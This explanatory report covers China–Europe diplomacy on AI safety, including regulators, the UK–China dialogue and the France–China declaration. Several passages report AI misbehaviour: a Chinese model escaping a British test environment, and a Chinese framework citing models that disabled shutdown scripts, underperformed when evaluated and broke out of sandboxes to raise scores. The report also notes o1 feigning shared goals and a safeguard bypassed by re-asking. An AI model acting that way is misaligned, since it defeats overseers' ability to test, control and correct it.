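# Cooperation between China and European states on AI safety

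## What AI safety means in China and in Europe, and who speaks for each

Cooperation between China and European states on AI safety consists of government talks, joint declarations, summits, expert meetings and a small amount of shared research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. "Europe" here includes Britain and Switzerland as well as the European Union and its members. Contacts date back to 2020, but most came after November 2023, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in England. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, cited that signature and a joint statement with France as signs of China's growing diplomatic interest in the subject.

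China and the EU both regulate AI heavily, but neither can contain its risks alone. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone in Europe can download, and both sides use or are affected by models built in the United States. In August 2026 the British government's testing institute was examining Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, when it bypassed the closed environment meant to hold it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A month later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions.

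The two sides also distrust each other. China's ambassador in London has complained that some in Britain stretch the idea of national security too far. Tom Abram, a French researcher interviewed in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), favours more dialogue but weighs it against Europe's dependence on Chinese technology and its trade imbalance with China.

AI safety means work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are general AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it.

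Official dialogue, or Track I, takes place between serving government officials. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together experts who do not speak for their governments but may inform them. After an official meeting, a government may publish a readout, which is its own summary of the meeting. Outsiders often have little other information about what happened. When Britain and China held their first AI dialogue in May 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found a Chinese readout with little detail and, at that point, no British one.

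### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (roughly, protection against accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers and hostile states), and translators differ on which English word to use. The Chinese standards committee TC260 publishes an "AI Safety Governance Framework", but *anquan* is translated as "security" in the committee's own name, which includes the word "Cybersecurity". When the framework's first edition came out, China Daily (2024) presented it as a framework on AI "security". *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of one national standard for generative AI by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses "Basic Safety Requirements" in the standard's title, while Concordia AI lists it as "basic security requirements". Ding uses both words in *ChinAI #343*, writing "Safety/Security".

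The Chinese term also covers matters that few Europeans would consider part of AI safety. In September 2026 State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The first was political security, by which he meant hostile forces using deepfakes and automated commenters to spread rumours and stir up opposition. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. He did not list loss of human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports scientific dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's conception are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

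Two governments can approve the same sentence in a joint text and mean different things by it. According to the Chinese readout of the May 2025 talks, Britain and China both support the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI. A British official will probably think of tests for dangerous capabilities, while a Chinese regulator can read the same words as including control over what chatbots tell the public. The vagueness may make such sentences easier to agree on, and it causes little trouble until somebody has to decide what a shared test or an incident notice should cover. Translation can also hide a difference, as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a turn towards crime and national security. Both names are usually translated the same way in Chinese.

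*Anquan* can also include safety in the European sense. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised" (Outlook India, *AI 'Breaking Loose'*).

### Who decides what in China

China's Foreign Ministry conducts the talks. Its Department of Arms Control, under director-general Sun Xiaobo, led the Chinese side in the first dialogue with Britain. By July 2026 Sun was the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, and he gave a briefing before that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference*, 2026). European diplomats thus deal with an official whose background is in arms control and who neither writes nor enforces China's AI rules.

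Hart, an American specialist quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said that Beijing often sent foreign ministry staff without technical knowledge to its AI talks with the Biden administration, and used those talks mainly to learn about the United States. This is one outsider's judgement of talks with the United States, not with European states. The Chinese delegation that met the British was broader, at least on paper, with officials from the economic planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

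That regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the most important within China. Abram calls it the central actor and credits it with the most consequential rules so far. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research ethics, and its 2023 guidelines require certain organisations to set up ethics review committees. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology contributes industry standards. The Standardization Administration is responsible for national standards and works through technical committees, of which the cybersecurity committee, TC260, is the most relevant to AI safety.

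TC260 works under the CAC's guidance. It organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies for its latest framework, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. The commentary says the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry, which then shape what companies do. Europeans might learn more about what Chinese developers will have to do in two years from TC260's drafts than from a diplomat's speech. Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the committee's standards plans this way in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, and found growing concern about abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

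According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks). At a panel the association held in Paris, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argued for global governance, according to *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

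Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit prominent scholars with creating the Association and expect it to face substantial difficulties at home. The Association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it has no regulatory powers and cannot make a Chinese company submit a model for testing.

### What binds Chinese developers and what is guidance

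China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would draft one, but its 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work on AI. In August 2026 Sun told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. By October legal experts were circulating drafts, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered.

The CAC and its partner ministries have instead issued rules for one application after another. Abram counts five main instruments:

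- rules on recommendation algorithms (2021)
- rules on deepfakes (2022)
- the Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023)
- a duty to label AI-generated content (2025)
- rules on AI companions, a draft in 2025 and in force since July 2026

The Interim Measures matter most for chatbots and the models behind them. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data, annotation and algorithms. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not count as offering a service. This gap matters to Europeans because downloaded weights are one of the main ways Chinese models reach them.

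Three Chinese national standards on generative AI took effect in November 2025. They are officially "recommended", but Concordia AI describes them as requirements in practice because companies must submit matching documents, such as keyword lists and test data, when they register an algorithm. The main standard lists 31 risks in five categories, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters removed that passage before the public draft and never restored it. In the requirements that companies must meet, officials have therefore mostly addressed content and present-day harms.

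Chinese guidance addresses frontier risks. The first edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, said that future AI might gather resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, added a principle of preventing loss of control. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

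In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) the language is much more concrete. The drafters observe in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at a self-accelerating pace, and ask whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. Under "behaviour deviating from expectations" they list models that take system privileges without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

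- models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts in order to keep working
- models that noticed they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse
- models that broke out of isolated test environments and intruded on real outside systems to raise their scores

A European safety researcher would recognise every item. A few pages later, TC260 lists certain countries' export controls as an "inherent" risk of AI, because they can cut off access to chips and software. This trade grievance appears in the same chapter as deceptive models, so a European delegation that proposes the framework as common ground should expect both to come up.

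The framework is guidance. Zhao points out that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training but gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to observe. Other official measures on frontier risk are also non-binding or unfinished. The revised Cybersecurity Law contains a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it adds no new legal requirements. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Outlook India reports that a mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted.

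Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out. Not all state experts consider loss of control urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. So Chinese officials can truthfully tell Europeans that they share the concern, but they cannot yet say that Chinese companies are required to act on it.

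### Who decides what in Europe

Europe has no single counterpart to the CAC or to China's Foreign Ministry. Different bodies, often in different capitals, hold the technical knowledge, the regulatory power and the right to negotiate.

Much of the technical knowledge is in London, at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer. The institute has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release, but it needs no permission to examine open-weight models, including Chinese ones. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes the institute's finding that a user could get past the cybersecurity safeguards on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, simply by asking again. The institute also provides the secretariat for the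 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence to which Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed.

The institute does not negotiate for Britain. At the May 2025 dialogue, Chris Jones, a director at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, led the British delegation, with colleagues from the science department, the Cabinet Office, the trade department and the embassy. Britain has no general AI statute, so its diplomats have little domestic law to defend or bargain with.

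The European Commission in Brussels holds the regulatory power. Its AI Office supervises what the EU's AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The office can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers, including Chinese ones that put models on the EU market. A Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website on the law, but the duties are binding. Chinese "recommended" standards are also nominally voluntary, but in practice they leave companies less choice than the code does.

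Who can negotiate for the EU depends on the subject. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council of member governments authorises talks on an agreement, and the Commission conducts them if they concern market rules. National security remains each member state's own responsibility under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act does not apply to military uses. The Commission can therefore discuss with the CAC how developers should test or label commercial models, but it cannot commit France or Germany on military AI.

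EU governments can issue their own declarations with China, as France did on AI in 2024, but they cannot offer Chinese developers easier terms than the AI Act allows. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, was set up in 2025 to coordinate existing state laboratories and has no regulatory powers. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and negotiate for themselves.

Standards are a less prominent point of contact. European standards organisations keep a seconded expert in China, whose project, SESEC, publishes accounts of TC260's work such as *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

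### Main contacts, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Contact | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | First EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue, with AI on the agenda | Official |
| September 2023 | Second EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue, in Beijing | Official |
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England | Unofficial |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit | Summit |
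| March 2024 | International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing | Unofficial |
| May 2024 | France and China issue a joint declaration on AI and global governance | Official |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain | Summit |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration at the World AI Conference | Conference |
| September 2024 | International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice | Unofficial |
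| February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris; launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association | Summit |
| May 2025 | First intergovernmental AI dialogue between Britain and China, in Beijing | Official |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference in Shanghai; China issues its Global AI Governance Action Plan | Conference |
| July 2025 | Chinese and foreign scientists sign the "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety | Unofficial |
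| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with a British secretariat and a contributor from Concordia AI | Research |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi | Summit |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first that Xi Jinping attends | Conference |

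## Talks between the British and Chinese governments

Britain and China have held one confirmed round of official talks devoted to AI, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Ministers have mentioned AI at several broader meetings before and since, more often as an industry than as a danger.

### The case for talks, October 2024

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) argued for such talks seven months before they began. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it on the day David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in Beijing. Lammy's government had promised to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge where it had to. Singer expected little movement on human rights or on Chinese influence operations in Britain, but he thought the two countries'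 security interests had come to align on the risks of advanced AI.

He reasoned that no government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, whichever country the model comes from. He also thought no government wants an AI system inside its army or power grid to lie to the people who built it. He pointed to o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. In tests, o1 showed a medium level of risk for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals.

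To show that Beijing had the same worry, Singer cited speeches and party documents. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of control. The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set long-term economic and social policy, had called for a regulatory body for AI safety and tied the subject to national security. A study guide edited by Xi Jinping and three advisers repeated the link. These sources are good evidence of what China's leaders wanted officials to think about, but weaker evidence of what regulators would require. The national standards finalised the following April omitted frontier risks. TC260's latest guidance covers them, so Singer's reading of the trend now looks stronger than it might have in 2025.

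He thought Britain was well placed to start because it had created the first AI safety institute, funded an international scientific report and invited China to the Bletchley summit. It could serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. For the content of the talks he took three proposals from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

- emergency preparedness, meaning a way to bring the safety authorities of several countries together quickly and a minimum set of preparations that each would make
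- a safety assurance framework, under which developers would stop work on models that showed certain levels of risk
- publicly funded, independent research on verification, so that outsiders such as auditors could check a developer's own safety tests

Singer chose these because he considered them unlikely to improve China's offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities or to reveal what Western models could do.

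He accepted that some cooperation would be unwise and ruled out joint work on content rules, since China requires generated text to reflect "core socialist values" and Britain is committed to free expression. He also conceded that technical exchanges about safety could make Chinese models more capable, and wanted Britain to examine each exchange beforehand, which he thought its own experts could do. This is probably hardest for verification research, because anyone checking whether a developer has properly tested a model for weapons knowledge has to handle some of that knowledge. Singer's condition that the research be secure and "nonproliferating" leaves open how to do this.

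### Contacts before the first round

In March 2025 Catherine West, a junior Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that British officials had been in regular contact with their Chinese counterparts on "AI safety issues" since the Bletchley summit, where a vice-minister had represented China. Her written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025), gave no dates, names or results.

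Britain and China have also discussed AI as an economic matter. Rachel Reeves, then Britain's finance minister, went to Beijing in January 2025 to restart an annual Economic and Financial Dialogue that had lapsed in 2019. Vice Premier He Lifeng listed AI, biomedicine and clean energy among the fields for closer economic cooperation, according to TRT World's *UK and China restart economic dialogue after years of strained relations*.

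A few days later the House of Lords debated that dialogue, and Lord St John of Bletso asked about AI governance. The Treasury minister, Spencer Livermore, had no answer ready and sent one later by letter. *FST letter on AI governance* (Livermore, 2024) is dated January 2024 but refers to events of January 2025. It describes the British institute's links with its foreign counterparts and Britain's work in the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the Council of Europe, but mentions no talks with China. West's answer two months later suggests that contacts existed, so perhaps the officials who briefed Livermore thought them too minor or too delicate to mention.

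In February 2025 Lammy received Wang Yi in London for the tenth Strategic Dialogue, the regular meeting of the two foreign ministers. They agreed to cooperate more closely in areas including energy, technology and AI, according to CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025). The first AI dialogue followed three months later.

### The dialogue of 20 May 2025

Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired the meeting, each with officials from four other bodies. The Chinese readout does not list Britain's AI Security Institute, though an institute staff member could have attended with the science department. Amit Thapar, the only science department official known by name to have been in Beijing with Jones that day, headed the department's international AI policy and did not test models. The readout also omits China's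 ministries of defence, public security and state security.

Most public information about the discussion comes from two short paragraphs in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The officials discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and each country's policies. According to the ministry, both sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation" towards sound, safe and orderly development. They agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance, to help developing countries build their own capacity, and to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024.

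Helping developing countries was a Chinese priority at the time. China and Zambia had founded a UN group for this purpose, which met in New York two weeks before the dialogue, as Concordia AI reported. A Foreign Ministry workshop in Beijing for 35 developing countries had ended three days before the British met Sun. British officials could easily support all of this, but it means the most specific commitments in the readout come from China's agenda, and none of them concerns dangerous models.

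On the same day, Jones's delegation visited the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent and two Chinese state internet bodies. China Daily reported that Jones presented Britain's AI strategy, praised the organisation's work and said he was willing to take part in its events. Those present included Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one expert proposal for a Chinese AI law, and the chief operating officer of Weibo, a large social network. For British officials who wanted to know where Chinese legislation was heading, talking to Zhang may have been as useful as the formal session.

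### Whether the officials discussed frontier risks

Without a British readout, Concordia AI thought it possible that the dialogue had covered frontier risks, because the British government often raises them, but said this was unconfirmed. Earlier statements from both sides give the idea some support. West had described the existing contacts as being about AI safety. Days before the dialogue, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, told a business forum that international cooperation was urgent and that AI needed risk testing and assessment.

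The Chinese ministry's readout does not establish whether the British raised loss of control. It contains no reference to a dangerous capability, a test, an incident or a particular model, and *anquan*, the word translated as "safe", is too broad to settle the question. The readout does indicate that the ministry wanted the meeting to be seen as friendly and general.

Chinese readouts can omit important details of what the British side said. After the foreign ministers met in June 2026, the British side reported that its minister had urged China to end its economic support for Russia's war in Ukraine. The Chinese side reported only that the two had exchanged views on Ukraine. The Chinese ministry could easily have left out a British warning about frontier models in May 2025 too, so the lack of one in its readout is weak evidence of whether Britain gave one.

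Parliament has not supplied the missing information. In October 2025 a member asked the Foreign Office to publish all contacts with China at ministerial and senior official level since July. The minister Seema Malhotra, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, referred the member to the government's website and ministers' social media accounts for ministers' meetings. The AI dialogue was a meeting of officials, so it would not appear among them.

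### January 2026: Starmer in Beijing and a forum on cyberattacks

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited China from 28 to 31 January 2026 with his business secretary, a Treasury minister and nearly 60 business and cultural organisations, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister visit to China* (2026). The announced results did not include AI safety. The Chinese side's list, given in Zhang's *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (2026), includes a partnership on climate and nature, a financial working group, a lower tariff on whisky, the return of a high-level security dialogue and 12 intergovernmental documents on subjects from agriculture to law enforcement. The list does not mention AI, even as an industry.

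The leaders may have discussed AI without agreeing on anything, but they agreed to hold new rounds of several regular dialogues within the year. Zhang named three of them: the Strategic Dialogue, the Economic and Financial Dialogue and the Joint Economic and Trade Commission. If either government had badly wanted a second AI dialogue in 2026, this was an obvious time to say so.

A week before Starmer arrived, Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported that British and Chinese security officials had set up a "Cyber Dialogue" after a run of hacking accusations. It was meant to improve communication, let officials discuss deterrence in private and keep disputes from escalating. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the governments had not made the agreement public.

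Diplomats would call the Cyber Dialogue a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another. Bloomberg's sources described it as a forum about hacking between states and did not present it as a channel for AI safety, but it could become useful for that too. Kimi K3's breakout from its British test environment showed that software can do things its operators did not order. If an AI agent running in one country broke into a network in the other, the victim's government would want to find out quickly whether anyone had intended it, and security officials who already knew each other could ask. It is not publicly known whether the Cyber Dialogue has met or has ever discussed AI.

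### A second AI dialogue in May 2026?

*China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), a news item from the regulatory news service MLex, appears to record a second round. According to the item, dated 20 May 2026, Sun and Jones chaired an AI dialogue between the two countries in Beijing "on Wednesday". Officials came from the same four Chinese and four British bodies as a year earlier, and the results match the 2025 readout in substance.

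MLex's use of "Wednesday" suggests a new meeting, since 20 May fell on a Wednesday in 2026 and on a Tuesday in 2025. But an editor who filed the 2025 Chinese statement under the wrong year would also have written "Wednesday". Jones's title is weak evidence that the text is new. MLex gives it as director of Technology and Analysis, while the English version of the 2025 readout has International Science and Technology. However, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun Ye, 2025), a report on the first meeting for the Chinese state broadcaster, gives the same title as MLex.

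The MLex item about a 2026 round is most likely a misdated repeat. Neither government appears to have published a readout of such a round. The foreign ministers met in the same city two weeks after its supposed date, and it would be odd for neither government's account of that meeting to mention the round if it had taken place. An annual meeting could fall on the same calendar day with the same chairs and departments, but this report counts only one round unless an official text confirms a second.

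### The foreign secretary's visit in June 2026

Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor, met Vice President Han Zheng and Wang Yi in Beijing on 2 June 2026. In the Chinese accounts, she spoke of AI as a field of business. She told Han that the two countries shared interests in trade and investment, AI, green development and climate, according to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026). She offered Wang deeper cooperation in trade, finance, energy, AI and climate change, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026). MLex (2026) summarised the same statement similarly. Wang asked Britain to treat Chinese companies fairly and to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way".

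By contrast, the UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* does not mention AI in its paragraphs on the Beijing meetings, which deal with the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, Ukraine, Sudan and Ebola, although it names AI among the priorities of the whole trip. AI safety comes up only in the passage on Shenzhen, the southern technology centre that Cooper visited the next day, where she pressed for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security after seeing Chinese advances in AI and robotics. The press release also quotes her on stronger partnerships in "AI security", but she was summing up her visits to both China and India, so the remark cannot be read as a claim about joint work with China.

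Cooper's remarks in Shenzhen are the clearest British statement on AI risk to come out of these talks. *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (Birbeck, 2026), published on a Chinese state website, reports that she praised what AI could do for productivity, growth and health care in a speech to a business audience. She then said that "we" had also been discussing its risks and the need for stronger governance, safety and security, including through the United Nations. She did not say with whom. If she meant Wang, the foreign ministers discussed safety but neither government mentioned it in its account of their meeting. She may instead have meant her hosts in Shenzhen, who have little say in China's AI rules.

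Cooper's meeting with the city's party secretary, Jin Lei, was mostly about business. Lin (2026), in *靳磊与英国外交大臣库珀一行会谈*, recorded Jin's hopes for trade, industrial technology and finance, and one remark by Cooper about exploring together where rapid change in AI should lead. She also toured a robotics institute that showed her uses of AI in hospitals and power grids. One of its directors, Shaoshan Liu, joined a discussion with her and afterwards wrote a newspaper article. Liu (2026), in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, argued that the major economies must build institutions and standards for intelligent machines, and that Britain's strengths in law and governance complement China's in manufacturing. Liu treats safety and industry as one project, so a British official who wants to discuss tests for weapons knowledge would need to separate the two.

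Lloyd reported in *Cooper dismisses ‘cancel culture’ foreign policy on visit to China* that the Foreign Office delegation carried disposable phones throughout the trip because of concern about Chinese espionage.

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister soon afterwards, on 20 July, with Ed Miliband as foreign secretary. A Chinese spokesman responded that China's policy towards Britain was consistent, according to Global Times' *China’s policy and position on developing China-UK relations are consistent* (2026). The UK government's summary of Burnham's first known call with Xi, *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026), does not mention AI. Xi called the two countries "major technology powers" and proposed cooperation on technology, education, health care and finance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi tells UK’s Burnham they have more common interests than differences*. A month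 later, Britain's finance minister spoke to Vice Premier He Lifeng and looked forward to the next economic dialogue, in London. HM Treasury's *Chancellor call with Vice Premier He Lifeng of China* (2026) does not mention AI either.

### What the channel has produced

Britain and China have announced no agreement on any of Singer's three proposals: joint preparations for an AI emergency, a shared threshold for stopping work on a dangerous model, and joint research on verification. The Cyber Dialogue comes closest to his idea of emergency preparedness, but it was set up to deal with hackers. The AI channel itself has publicly produced only a meeting, a general promise to keep talking and some acquaintance between officials.

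The best argument for keeping the dialogue is that Jones already knows Sun, who now coordinates AI affairs for the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Britain tests Chinese open-weight models and may find something in one that Chinese authorities ought to hear about, which Jones could then raise with Sun. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value their own country's talks for what these reveal about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, and British officials could learn from theirs too. Concordia AI argued in 2025 that, with American talks apparently stalled, a British dialogue could keep one channel open between China and a major Western country.

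Washington and Beijing no longer need Britain as a bridge, at least while their own talks last. In September 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue, with a channel for reporting incidents and a first session planned for November. The American treasury secretary named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither London nor Beijing has said anything as specific about the talks between Britain and China.

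Sceptics can also point to January 2026, when Britain and China agreed on a list of concrete measures, including the tariff on whisky, none of which concerned AI safety. General distrust cannot fully explain this omission, because the two governments were able to agree on other matters. Either nobody pushed hard for an AI agreement or officials found nothing they could safely share.

The public record supports the sceptics, but it comes mostly from one side, and private exchanges may have achieved more. Low expectations are little reason to end the talks, since a day of them takes little time or money. A second round would be more useful than the first if the two governments agreed on whom to call when a model from one country causes damage in the other.

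## China's agreements with France and other European states

On 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to France, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. The declaration is France's main channel to China on AI, whereas Britain's is a meeting of officials. Its ten points range from copyright to cyberattacks and cover more subjects than the Chinese readout of the British dialogue a year later, but they do not assign any official to act on them.

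### What a leaders' declaration can do

Diplomats usually negotiate a leaders' declaration before the visit at which it is issued. They consult other ministries, and sometimes outside experts, and send the final wording up for approval. The declaration is a political promise, not a treaty, so parliaments do not ratify it and courts do not enforce it. A government that ignores it risks little more than some embarrassment and losing the other side's goodwill.

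Officials can still use the agreed wording. A French civil servant who wants to meet China's internet regulator can cite a sentence that Xi approved, and a Chinese official who might hesitate to discuss AI with foreigners has political cover to do so. Diplomats can also reuse the wording in later texts and at the United Nations.

The two presidents treated AI as a matter for common positions, and not yet for projects or contracts. According to China Daily (2024), France and China signed 18 cooperation documents during the visit, in fields such as aviation, food and green development. The AI declaration was one of four joint statements they issued separately. The other three covered the Middle East, biodiversity and oceans, and agriculture.

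When Macron visited China in April 2023, France committed to keep processing Chinese companies' licence applications fairly, including for 5G networks, within the limits of its national security laws. This appears in the *Joint statement by the French Republic and the People's Republic of China*, published by the French Consulate in Hong Kong. The commitment is unenforceable, but France's compliance can be checked, and a Chinese company that was refused a licence could cite the
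 statement to a French minister.

An agreement is easier to follow up when it names people and dates. France and Canada issued their own AI declaration in September 2024 (Government of Canada, 2024). It gave officials colleagues to contact by providing for a co-chaired working group, and deadlines to meet by looking ahead to Canada's G7 presidency and France's AI summit, both in 2025.

### The declaration of May 2024, point by point

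Kankanews, a Shanghai state media site, carries the full Chinese text. In short, the two countries made these points:

1. AI is important for development and innovation but also brings challenges, so its development, its *anquan* and suitable international governance are all essential.
2. They will take effective measures against the "potential and actual risks" of AI, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024).
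3. They will go on discussing models of international governance. These should be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology but protect personal data, the users of AI and people whose works AI systems use.
4. They support safe, reliable and trustworthy AI and want different governance frameworks to be compatible. They will build on UN work, such as that of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.
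5. The risks are global, so states should cooperate to protect international security and stability while respecting sovereignty and fundamental rights.
6. They welcome the Bletchley Declaration. China is willing to join France's 2025 summit and help prepare it, and invites France to the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and its high-level meeting on governance.
7. States, especially developing ones, should get help to defend themselves against cyber threats, including those linked to AI.
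8. AI must serve the public interest and respect the UN Charter. It should help with climate, biodiversity, farming, education and health, and poorer countries need help to build their own capacity.
9. AI should be open to everyone and respect cultural and linguistic diversity, with online content that people can reach and find.
10. AI will change work profoundly. Both countries are examining how to use its potential while preventing harm to jobs and workers.

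Point 2 contains the strongest commitment on safety, but it is hard to tell whether it has been kept because the presidents did not say which risks they meant or which measures would count. The specific concerns elsewhere in the text are data, authors' rights, cyberattacks, language and jobs. The text does not mention loss of human control, biological weapons or tests for dangerous capabilities. It comes closest in point 6, where France and China indirectly endorsed concerns about deliberate misuse and problems of control by referring to the Bletchley Declaration, which covers both.

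Neither government had to change anything to comply. France could count the EU's AI Act, then almost finished, as an effective measure, and China could count its Interim Measures for generative AI. Personal data was also an easy subject because both countries already had laws on it. The two governments promised only to consider labour issues.

The first point again raises the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes the two countries as promising to foster the "development and safety" of AI, while Xinhua uses "development and security".

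Some of the other wording looks like a trade between the two sides. French governments have long campaigned for authors' rights and for the French language online, and Chinese diplomats regularly insist on sovereignty, the UN and the needs of developing countries. Point 5 includes both "sovereignty" and "fundamental rights" but gives no indication of which should take precedence if a government uses AI to censor its citizens.

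The 2024 declaration does not mention military AI, although both countries have nuclear weapons and point 5 is about international security. It does not exclude the subject either. The statement from the Paris summit nine months later covers only civilian uses, according to a footnote in the French version published by the Gendarmerie nationale. The declaration would therefore give French and Chinese officials a little more room to raise military questions, if they wanted to.

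### Zeng Yi's account

Zeng Yi, a professor of AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the only person linked to the drafting in press reports of the time. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024) says he "participated in the formation of the declaration", and Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* also says he took part in the drafting. Neither explains which passages he worked on or who his French counterparts were. He also sat on the UN advisory body mentioned in point 4, so he may well have worked on that passage.

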